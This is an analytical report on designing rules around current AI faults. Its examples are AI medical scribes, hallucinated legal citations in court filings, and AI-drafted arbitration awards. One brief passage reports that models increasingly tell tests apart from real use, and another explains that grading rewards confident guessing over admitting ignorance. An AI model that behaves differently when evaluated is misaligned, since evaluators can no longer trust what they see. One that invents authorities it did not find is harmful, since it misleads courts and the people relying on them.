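# Whether to Design Rules Around the Flaws AI Has Now or Expect Them to Be Fixed

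## The choice and its two possible errors

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually respond to a fault. Language models, the systems that write and answer in ordinary prose, sometimes present a false statement as fact, an error called hallucination. A court or a medical board may respond by requiring a person to check their output. But AI systems change within months. The fault may shrink to almost nothing, persist, or be replaced by another, while the rule still takes time and money at every use. Rule-makers must decide how far to design rules around the faults AI has now, and how far to count on someone fixing them.

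Doctors face this decision over AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. During a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024, physicians graded 356 drafts from one such program. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of the drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose in the treatment plan or a diagnosis of diabetes in a patient who did not have it. The figure is rough because the graders were volunteers judging notes from their own clinics. In the software vendor's editing data, physicians had left 143 of 960 notes unchanged. They may have read those notes and found nothing to correct, since two-thirds of the graded drafts had no errors.

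In New South Wales, Australia, doctors who use an AI scribe must practise what regulators call human review, in which a person checks or approves the AI's output before it takes effect. The Health Professional Councils Authority, in *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* (2025), tells them to check the record every time and says there is "no safe point" at which they can stop. It gives no error rate at which this instruction would lapse. If one draft in twenty contained a dangerous mistake, few people would object. But suppose the next scribe made such a mistake in one note in 200, and its successor in one note in 5,000. At some point, the time doctors spend rereading correct notes would do more good if they spent it on patients. The profession doesn't know when or whether that point will come, but it has to write a rule now.

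### Two ways to be wrong

The profession could make either of two errors, both much older than AI. It could keep the check as an *outdated rule*, which is a rule still in force after the fault behind it has become too rare to justify the burden. Or it could show *premature trust* by removing the check, or never imposing one, before anyone has fixed the fault it guards against.

US aviation regulations long kept two-engine airliners on routes within sixty minutes of an airport, on the premise that two engines were less safe than three or four. The Federal Aviation Administration explained in the Federal Register (2003) that a new generation of very reliable twin-engine aircraft invalidated that premise in the 1980s. The agency relaxed the limit through exceptions, allowing 75 minutes on Caribbean routes in 1977 (Chiles 2007) and making further allowances from 1985. Yet in 2003 sixty minutes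 was still the default, and an airline needed the agency's authorization to exceed it. The limit hurt airlines that owned capable aircraft but could not fly them on the best routes, and presumably hurt their passengers too.

England made the opposite error. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone using a computer-produced document as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Commission believed the system "would work fairly" without section 69. The minister Paul Boateng cited "rapid advances in computer technology" when he argued for repeal in the Commons in 1999 (quoted in Labour Hub's *What happens when Justice presumes computers are always reliable?*, 2023). From 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly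 unless someone could show otherwise.

Over the same years, the Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches, relying on figures from Horizon, its faulty accounting system. In *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt*, Elkington writes that more than 900 people were convicted on Horizon data between 1999 and 2015, and asks how far the repeal of section 69 made this possible. Section 69 might not have saved them, because a court could have accepted a routine assurance that the system was sound. But the repeal removed the only requirement that the prosecution give that assurance.

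An outdated rule does a little harm to many people, such as the doctor who rereads a correct note and the patient who waits longer for an appointment, while premature trust does great harm to a few. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conclude from this difference that regulators will tend to be too cautious. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* points out that the victims of a harmful drug can be identified, so the error gets corrected, but nobody can name the patients who would have benefited from a drug the agency kept off the market.

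That's a good argument where harm is visible, but in the Horizon case it wasn't, because each defendant looked like one more dishonest shopkeeper. The presumption left each defendant to find the flaw in a system they had not built, and the error took about two decades to correct. A wrong dose in a medical record could similarly stay hidden, since a later doctor reading it has no reason to suspect the scribe.

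Which companies bear the burden of caution depends on how the regulator tests. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* models a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run experiments before applying for approval. When the experiment period is short, wrongful rejections fall mostly on smaller firms, and wrongful approvals go more often to larger ones, for whom experiments are cheaper. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. So an established vendor may have little reason to object to a costly requirement that keeps out smaller rivals, and a rule can stay in place after it has stopped serving its purpose because the industry doesn't oppose it.

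### Why the timing is hard

Waiting for the facts is also risky, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and expensive. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. His example was the automobile. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

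A medical board that writes its rule on AI scribes today has little evidence beyond a few pilots. If it waits five years, clinics will have organized their work around whatever was allowed in the meantime. If doctors could sign notes without reading them, managers will have filled the spare minutes with appointments, and a new duty to read will mean cancelling some. If doctors had to read the notes, software, training and insurance will all be based on their doing so.

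The dilemma does not always hold, because regulators have controlled some technologies in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds many successes. New products often do harm in familiar ways. A novel factory, for example, still emits known pollutants, which regulators know how to measure and limit. Regulators have had more trouble with risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. AI scribes seem to pose both kinds of risk. The harm from a wrong dose is well understood, but it is much less clear how carefully doctors will read a draft that is nearly always right. According to the article, though, catching up late works only where the damage done in the meantime is reversible.

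Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) note in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*. He advised choosing courses that are easy to correct and keeping several options open. That advice assumes institutions that can notice a mistake and act on it quickly, but legislatures and agencies are slow. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe this pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. They add that detailed mandates can freeze early assumptions into law. A slow institution is therefore liable to both errors, imposing a safeguard late and then removing it late. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), officials in the US states discussed AI policy only after the technology was in wide use, and the option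 of slowing or refusing its adoption hardly came up.

Evidence can be out of date by the time it is published. The Davis pilot ended in August 2024, and its results appeared in April 2026. If the rate of dangerous errors had been halving every year, which nobody has shown, it would have fallen from the reported 5.3% to about 1.7% by then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the broader problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

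Some writers answer that governments should start sooner. John Frank Weaver urged in 2014 that they regulate AI "early and often", and the bioethicist Wendell Wallach argued for control "upstream", before a technology is entrenched. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) objects that Wallach has only restated Collingridge. The objection is fair up to a point, because wanting to act early does not give regulators the knowledge they lack at that stage.

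A better argument for acting early doesn't require that knowledge. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with an epidemic. Closing a border early, on thin evidence, can stop an outbreak, but by the time the evidence is excellent, closing it may achieve nothing. The case for strong action can therefore weaken as the evidence improves when harm spreads from system to system. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on the fault. A wrong dose at one clinic doesn't spread to others, but a defect in a language model shared by thousands of clinics reaches all of them at once.

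### A break-even calculation

A little arithmetic shows what the decision turns on. The figures here are an illustration and describe no real scribe. Let a check cost *k* each time someone performs it. The fault occurs in a fraction *f* of outputs, the check catches a share *c* of the faults, and each fault that gets through does harm worth *h*. The expected harm that one check prevents is then

B = f · c · h

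and the check is worth keeping while B is greater than k. Take a fault in 5% of notes, a reader who catches 80% of them, harm of $2,000 per uncaught fault, and $20 of a doctor's time per check. Then B = 0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $80, and every check returns four times its cost.

Now let the fault become half as common each year while everything else stays the same.

| Years from now | Fault frequency | Harm prevented per check (B) | Gain after the $20 cost |
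|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | $80 | $60 |
| 1 | 2.5% | $40 | $20 |
| 2 | 1.25% | $20 | $0 |
| 3 | 0.625% | $10 | −$10 |
| 4 | 0.31% | $5 | −$15 |

After two years the check is no longer worth doing, and the rule requiring it is outdated. The fault still turns up in one note in eighty by then, much more often than most people would guess if told the check was not worth doing.

The result depends heavily on the catch rate *c*, which varies a lot with who does the checking. An older study of dictation software, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes through two rounds of correction. The error rate was 7.4% in the raw text, 0.4% after a professional transcriptionist had edited it, and 0.3% after the doctor had signed. The transcriptionist removed about 95% of the errors, and the doctor removed perhaps a quarter of the rest,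 which were presumably the hard ones. If the catch rate in the example is 25% instead of 80%, B falls from $80 to $25, and the check barely pays even today. The catch rate may also drop as the AI improves, because readers relax. The physician Robert Wachter told Medical Economics (2026) that after 49 perfect notes, nobody gives the fiftieth full attention.

Steady halving is a kind assumption, because it lets everyone see the break-even point coming. Often the question is cruder. A vendor announces that a new version has cured the fault, and the announcement is either true or false. Call the probability that it is true *p*. If the profession keeps the check, it pays k for certain and prevents harm worth B only if the cure has failed, which has probability 1 − p. Dropping the check is right when (1 − p) · B is less than k, which rearranges to

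p > 1 − k/B

With the original figures, the threshold is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. A regulator who is, say, 60% confident that the fault is gone should therefore still keep the check. Keeping a useless check wastes $20 per note, while dropping a useful one loses $60 of net benefit, so the odds that the fault is gone must be at least three to one to justify dropping the check. The required confidence rises with the stakes. If an uncaught fault does $20,000 of harm, B is $800 and the threshold is 97.5%.

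### What the calculation leaves out

The formula treats harm as something that someone can settle by paying a sum of money, but money can't undo a prison term based on false evidence or a death from the wrong dose. An average of $2,000 may also conceal many trivial slips and one catastrophe. Kolt and colleagues warn that failures in systems built on the same underlying model can be correlated, so harm may appear in thousands of records in the same week. Where a mistake is irreversible, it makes sense to require more than the 75% and to accept some extra expense for the chance to learn more before deciding. Economists call the value of that chance option value.

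The choice also depends on *f*, which often nobody knows. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of scribes, points out that published rates differ partly because researchers count different things. The Davis physicians found hallucinations in 11.5% of notes. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites other research that found them in about 1.5% of sentences. The second rate may be no improvement, because a program that invents 1.5% of its sentences at random will put an invention in about one in seven ten-sentence notes. The people who check the notes also count the faults, so if they stop checking, the rate could climb again without anyone knowing.

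New faults can also replace the old ones. Dictation software misheard words, and readers could often spot the errors because the sentences made no sense. Scribes built on language models write fluent sentences, and one of the failures *Beyond human ears* lists is a record of an examination that never took place. A rule about misheard words would have been nearly obsolete when these scribes arrived, but someone would have needed to read the note as much as before. The *f* in the formula has to cover every fault the check might catch, including those nobody has thought to look for yet. A vendor's figures for the old fault don't measure the rest.

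The formula also assumes that the profession can easily drop the check as soon as it stops being worthwhile. Suppose instead that it adopts the check now and can never repeal it, with the fault halving yearly and the number of notes constant. The early gains outweigh the later losses for a little over five and a half years, after which the total losses exceed the total gains. That point comes sooner if the number of notes is growing. A permanent rule can therefore do more harm than good overall even when the check is well worth having today. Restoring a lost safeguard is no easier than repealing a rule. In January 2025, the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked whether the presumption about computers was still fit for purpose, a quarter of a century after the presumption took effect and more than five years after a judge had ruled on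 Horizon's failings. By then, so many prosecutions relied on computer records that restoring the old section 69 unchanged might have applied it to every text message.

The faults discussed so far, such as a misheard dose, tend to disappear as AI becomes more capable, but some other dangers get worse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That danger comes from the same scientific skill that makes the models useful. For such a danger, the trend in the table reverses. If the danger doubles annually, a $20 check that prevents only $5 of harm today begins to pay for itself after two years, and the problem grows while a regulator waits for the technology to mature. Bengio and colleagues also find that models have become more likely to distinguish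 tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before release.

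## Invented citations in court filings

The same kind of fault, fluent text containing something false, reached the courts in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. A treaty, the Montreal Convention, gave him two years to sue, and he had missed the deadline by months. His lawyers needed earlier decisions holding that the airline's bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, and OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT supplied several that did not exist. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when opposing counsel and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers vouched for them in sworn statements. They also filed what they presented as copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty for bad faith.

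Lawyers were soon expected to know about *Mata v. Avianca*. Courts then had to decide whether to write new rules about AI or enforce existing ones, and many lawyers expected better software to resolve the issue soon.

### How a model invents a case

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on what is likely to come next. A legal citation has a rigid form: two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Thousands of documents repeat the details of a landmark case, so the model usually gets them right. For an obscure case, the model may have learned the form but not the details, and then it fills in plausible ones. One invented decision in *Mata*, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, listed a real federal judge on its panel.

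A request like "Find me a case holding that bankruptcy stops the clock" makes the problem worse because it presupposes that such a case exists. Jacob Canter, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, told Law360 in *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* that a search of an older legal database would have returned no results. Restrepo and colleagues argue that models are therefore most likely to fail on unsettled questions, where a lawyer most wants help. Their evidence is a deliberately simplified mathematical model, which illustrates how text could go from correct to invented but doesn't measure how often it does.

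Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, draws on work by Kalai and colleagues to explain why a model invents a citation instead of reporting that it found nothing. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers train and grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and leaving a blank would score better. Most tests use the first scoring system, though the second is much closer to how a court treats a wrong answer.

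Even recent models are bad at citing cases without a search tool. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested 21 of them on supplying or completing case citations from memory, and the best scored below 7 out of 100. Telling the models to admit uncertainty reduced the number of confidently invented citations but didn't increase the number of correct ones.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program first searches a database and then gives the model real documents to write from. That deals with cases that don't exist, but the model can still go wrong about what a real case holds. Three faults need separating here, because they take very different amounts of work to catch:

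- A **nonexistent case** takes a minute or so to expose, since a lookup finds nothing or finds a case with another name.
- A **false quotation** from a real case takes a little longer, because someone has to open the decision and search for the words.
- A **misdescribed case** exists and may be on the right subject, but does not support the point. Someone has to read it to find out.

A brief filed in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, contained the second and third faults. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. It cited one real decision as reversing a sanction that the court had affirmed. Elrod observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements about real cases.

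### Rules about AI and rules about filings

Some judges responded to *Mata* with what this report calls a flaw-specific rule, one that names a particular AI tool or fault. Judge Brantley Starr in Texas, who was among the first, required everyone filing in his court to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of the document or that someone had checked the AI's text against a traditional legal database. At least 300 judges have since adopted orders or local rules on the subject, according to National Law Review's *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* (2025). Their requirements vary considerably. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in Pennsylvania requires filers to identify the AI-generated portions and name the tool. The Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page. Judge Sharon Coleman in Illinois forbids using AI to draft memoranda.

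Other courts relied on a general duty that applies whether a false citation came from a chatbot, an associate or the lawyer's own memory. In federal trial courts, this duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is decades older than ChatGPT. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law (or a serious argument for changing it) supports the legal claims and that evidence supports the factual claims.

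A three-judge subcommittee of the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule much like Starr's, under which filers would certify that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and many objected that existing rules already required accurate filings. In 2024 the court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

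*Fletcher* tested that decision in February 2026. The lawyer who signed the brief did not mention AI in her first explanation to the court, and admitted using it only when the judges asked her directly. They fined her $2,500 under the appeals courts' own disciplinary rule and their inherent power to punish abuse. Elrod wrote that "the rules we have are well equipped" for such cases, but also that the problem was "getting worse—not better". The old rules were sufficient to punish the lawyer. But in 2024 the court had concluded that they were sufficient to *deter* such conduct, and Elrod's account of the following two years makes that conclusion hard to defend.

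Florida's Supreme Court has replaced several local courts' orders on AI disclosure and certification with a single statewide rule. Since 15 June 2026, everyone who signs a filing must represent that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026) explains that the rule covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers, and that penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Hallucination prompted the change, but the required statement doesn't mention AI, and filers don't have to disclose using it. If AI stopped inventing citations, the rule would still require only a harmless promise to cite accurately. Texas has proposed a similar representation, as Demir reports, and California's state bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify citations.

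### Whether disclosure adds anything

National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could* (2026) argues that disclosure rules add nothing useful to Rule 11. A lawyer who files citations without checking them has already broken the promise Rule 11 requires, and will presumably sign a disclosure certificate just as carelessly. The court learns that the certificate was false only after the fake case is in the record. The *Fletcher* brief fits this account, because a disclosure form would probably not have stopped a lawyer who did not volunteer her use of AI when a court demanded an explanation.

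The article's other evidence is weaker. It presents the growing number of cases as evidence that disclosure requirements don't work, but AI use was growing at the same time, and the article does not compare courts that have such requirements with courts that don't. The requirements may have prevented some bad filings even as the total rose.

Disclosure might help people without a lawyer in a way that Rule 11 doesn't. They may never have heard of the rule, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several courts that found such people unaware that AI can invent cases. A form with a question about AI would at least warn them, but a plain warning on the court's website or filing page could do the same without asking anyone to disclose AI use. Some legal scholars told Law360 that disclosure orders may discourage people from using AI and add an obstacle for those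 who can't afford a lawyer.

Disclosure might also help a busy clerk decide which filings to check first, but only while few filers use AI. Once most of them do, nearly every filing will carry the label, and it will no longer help her choose. It is also getting hard to say what counts as using AI. In one English case in the database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, two invented cases came from the AI summary that Google places above its search results. A lawyer who had only "googled it" might honestly certify that he had used no generative AI.

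So disclosure rules are likely to lose their value because AI is everywhere, whether or not anyone has stopped it from inventing citations.

### Making the filer produce the case

Two proposals would replace the promise with a test. *Preventing Fabricated AI Legal Authorities* sets out the first, a rule that every citation in an electronic filing must include a working link to an official source or a reputable legal database. A lawyer who tried to link to an invented case would discover that it wasn't there. New York's Commercial Division has allowed its judges to require such links since 2020, before AI-invented citations became a problem, so the idea is at least workable.

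The second proposal, from *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations*, is that lawyers file a copy of every case they cite. The court's software would compare the list of citations with the copies and reject the filing if one were missing. The lawyers in *Mata* did produce texts of hallucinated cases, contrary to the article's argument that nobody can because such cases have no text. A copy is only good evidence if it comes from a source the filer can't alter, which is an advantage of links. But a link can lead to the wrong case. The reference given for *Varghese* belonged to a real but different case, so a link built from the volume and page numbers would have worked, and a person or program would still have to compare the names.

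Both tests work whatever tool the lawyer used, and both would still take little effort if invented citations became rare, because software can do most of the checking. Neither would catch a filing that misdescribes a real case. Copies of the cited cases would help a little with false quotations, since a program could search them for the quoted words.

Both are also aimed at lawyers. The model hyperlink rule exempts people who represent themselves unless a judge orders otherwise. But Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, found that 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database on 12 October 2026, or 59%, involved people without a lawyer. The exemption is understandable because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the federal courts' own records system charges by the page and the free alternatives are incomplete. In Canada, where a free database covers all the courts, one tribunal could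 fairly say that checking a citation takes only a simple search. Case law may have to be free to access before any rule requires everyone to prove their citations.

AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked several models, most of them with search tools, to find them. GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in the company's own agent software, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Newer models may do better. Even at these rates, the flags would help a clerk decide where to look, but a court could hardly use them to reject filings automatically.

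### The forecast of mid-2025

In mid-2025 lawyers told Law360 that generative AI tools would be nearly free of hallucinations within six to 18 months. One optimist, Shawn Helms of McDermott Will & Emery, expected the tools to become so good that lawyers would stop checking their output properly and "it will be okay 99.9%" of the time. The 18 months run to the end of 2026, so we can say how the forecast turned out.

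Legal research tools started out well short of what their vendors had promised. A LexisNexis post from spring 2024, quoted in LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), described "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford study of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products, then found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries. Those figures still circulate, but they describe products from 2024. They also cover much more than invented cases, such as an answer in which Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

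Later results are harder to summarize because the researchers measured different things. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which 127 law students did legal tasks with or without AI. Students using a tool that searched a legal database turned in about as much made-up material as those using no AI, while those using a reasoning model without such a search introduced hallucinations.

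Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or the name didn't match the reference, so false quotations and misdescriptions didn't count. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024. It then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, although extrapolating from the first few models would have predicted a rate close to zero.

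The most recent evidence, *NitiBench+* (November 2026), is also the most favourable. It tested 33 models on questions about Thai statutes. The best almost never invented a law, even without a search tool. When given one, all 13 proprietary models invented none or almost none, while some small models that rarely or never used the tool invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. Thai statutes are an easier test than American case law because they form a closed list, unlike the millions of court decisions. Still, the forecast looks roughly right about nonexistent authorities for people using a good model that searches.

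It looks wrong for misdescribed cases. In October 2026 Demir gave ten models passages from US court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, he replaced the right answer with "none of these". The six models that generate text chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Most of the six were small, cheap models working without search, and the test was deliberately awkward, so the figures don't indicate the error rate in real briefs, but they do show that models still guess.

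*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the coverage of the database used to check citations determines the hallucination rate that researchers report. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect when one weaker model flagged 66% of the genuine citations that were missing from a free case-law database.

### Why cases rose while tools improved

The number of cases rose steeply even as the best tools improved. Charlotin's database held about 160 at the start of July 2025, soon after the forecast. Demir reports that it held 2,203 by 19 October 2026, including 933 in which someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Matthew Lee, a barrister, had expected better technology to have solved the problem by now, but he writes in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that he "was proved wrong". Lee's list, Charlotin's database, and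 the lists from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* and the Canadian legal publication National Magazine (2026) all count somewhat different things.

| Compiler | What the count includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | Decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied reliance on AI-invented material, plus some where AI use was only alleged | 2,203 by 19 October 2026, of which 1,264 date from 2026 |
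| UIC Law Library | US federal cases with AI-induced fabrications, misquotations or misstatements | 367 in 2025; more than 220 in January–March 2026 |
| National Magazine | Canadian decisions that flagged fictitious citations; courts found or presumed AI use in 74% | 7 in 2024; 80 in 2025; 51 in 2026 up to 13 April |
| Lee | UK entries, including suspected and disputed ones | 100 by 28 October 2026 |

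None of these figures is an error rate, because they leave out false citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings involved AI. Charlotin's list also includes cases that ended in a warning, so it is not a list of sanctions. Some cases are added to the list late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025, but by October 2026 the list held 939 cases from before 2026. Because more than 200 old cases were found in between, part of any increase reflects better searching.

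Even a perfect count of filings with invented citations could rise while the tools improved, if more filings involved AI. As a hypothetical example, if 10,000 filings involved AI and 4% of them contained an invented citation, there would be 400 bad filings. If the rate dropped to 1% while the number of filings involving AI grew to 100,000, there would be 1,000. The count falls only if the error rate drops by a larger factor than use grows.

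Longer lists of citations add to this. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and cite less familiar cases, which are harder to verify. Suppose an older model gets 2% of citations wrong and puts five in a brief. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad citation is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. For a newer model that gets only 1% wrong but cites 20 cases, the chance is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, which is nearly double even though the error rate per citation is half as high.

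A judge counts briefs that contain invented citations, while a vendor counts the invented citations themselves, so both can be right even if they report different trends. The forecasters were predicting the vendor's count. A court that relaxed its checks because of their forecast would have trusted AI too soon, even if the forecast had come true.

### The model, the tool or the lawyer

The choice of tool clearly matters, given the findings about searching in the trial with law students and the Thai results, but court records don't show how much. Vaquill found that nobody had established which tool the lawyer used in 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name products sold specifically to lawyers, which a firm's ban on ChatGPT alone would not have covered.

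Carelessness about citations is also older than AI. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360 that lawyers had often cited cases to her that did not support their arguments. Liu and colleagues' software found more than ten human citation errors in briefs written before 2022. AI has made it easier to produce a brief without reading anything, and lawyers who are short of time do so. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. This may not mean that small firms are more prone to the problem, because they make up most of the profession. Large firms with money and written policies have made the same mistake. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, notes that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, apologized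 to a judge in April for a filing with invented citations.

As a rough calculation, if a bad citation does $3,000 of harm (the median sum in Vaquill's count of US cases where lawyers had to pay) and a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, the two faults have different thresholds for checking. Looking up a case takes a minute and costs $5, so it is worthwhile if more than one citation in 600 is invented. Reading the relevant part of the case might take 20 minutes and cost $100, which is worthwhile if more than one in 30 is misdescribed. For the best tools with search, the rate of invented authorities may already be near or below the first threshold, but nobody has shown that the rate of misdescriptions is below the second. The $3,000 figure is surely too low for the worst cases, since it leaves out harm to the client. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the judge permanently dismissed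 the plaintiffs' claims, on top of sums that Vaquill puts at over $110,000.

When a filing cites a nonexistent case, then, the model made the error, but it reached the judge only because nobody took a minute to look it up. I would put most of the blame on habit, at least for lawyers. People without a lawyer often have no legal database and don't know they need one, so a better free tool would do them more good than a heavier penalty. Models also still misdescribe real cases, and for now the only dependable remedy is to read the case. When the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers in June 2026, it held that a competent lawyer who has checked that the citations are real "must also read and reason", in a passage quoted by the law firm Steptoe.

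The next fault may not involve citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction contained police testimony invented by ChatGPT (The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*). A hyperlink rule would not have caught the false testimony, nor would the sentence Florida added to its certificate, which covers only legal authorities. Rule 11, which was not written with AI in mind, requires evidence for statements of fact as well as law.

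## AI as judge or arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private organization that resolves disputes outside the courts, began offering a program that drafts decisions. Some objections to such a program are *flaw-based*, meaning they would no longer apply if it stopped making mistakes. Others are *principled*, and would apply even if it never made one. People often raise both kinds together, which makes the resulting rules hard to revise, because when the software improves, nobody knows how much of the case for a rule remains.

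### A program that drafts awards

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private person decide their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the decision, called an award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an AI Arbitrator that handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents, without live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards and that nobody has to use it.

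Under the *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the claimant pays $2,500 to file, and the other party has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee and, where the parties had already agreed to AAA arbitration, handles the case in the traditional way. If it agrees, each side submits its arguments and evidence, then comments on an AI program's summaries of them. The program picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster and drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing, normally within five business days of the parties' last chance to comment. According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

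The American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises that its AI arbitrator delivers decisions 20–25% faster and at 35–45% lower cost. Those figures can hardly come from finished cases. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed much the same numbers to "early testing" in October 2025, before the launch. As of March 2026 the program had not produced a single award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides must consent. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the AAA has also said cases could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%, or about twice the advertised one. But if both sides use all the time the rules allow, even a case without a counterclaim takes at least nine weeks. None of these figures measure whether the AI's drafts were right.

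The AAA's own limits on the program reflect both kinds of objection. The AAA says the program is "not yet" suited to complex cases, and it plans to add other types of dispute as the technology matures. But it promises that humans will always oversee the program, however good it gets.

### Volokh's test

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, would treat the human signature as temporary too. He assumes that only the output matters. If a program diagnoses illness reliably enough, we should use it, and he sees no reason to treat judging differently. But he thinks an AI judge would have to give written reasons, because results alone wouldn't be credible.

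His next premise is that a program should be measured against the average person doing the job, since that is whom it would replace. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. The program and ten average performers each complete, say, ten tasks, and ten experts grade the work without knowing whose it is. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. A program meant for the Supreme Court would have to compete with experienced appellate judges.

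On questions of law, Volokh would have the experts grade arguments by how persuasive they are. A program that can write winning briefs could write one for each possible result and then adopt the most persuasive. If that argument persuades the experts, they have thereby concluded that the result is correct. Volokh expects this to be his most controversial claim.

Finally, he would promote AI the way a law firm promotes an associate. He argues that if judges keep adopting a program's drafts, it makes sense to let the program decide. He adds that developers would have to protect the program against hacking and the federal and state constitutions would probably need changing.

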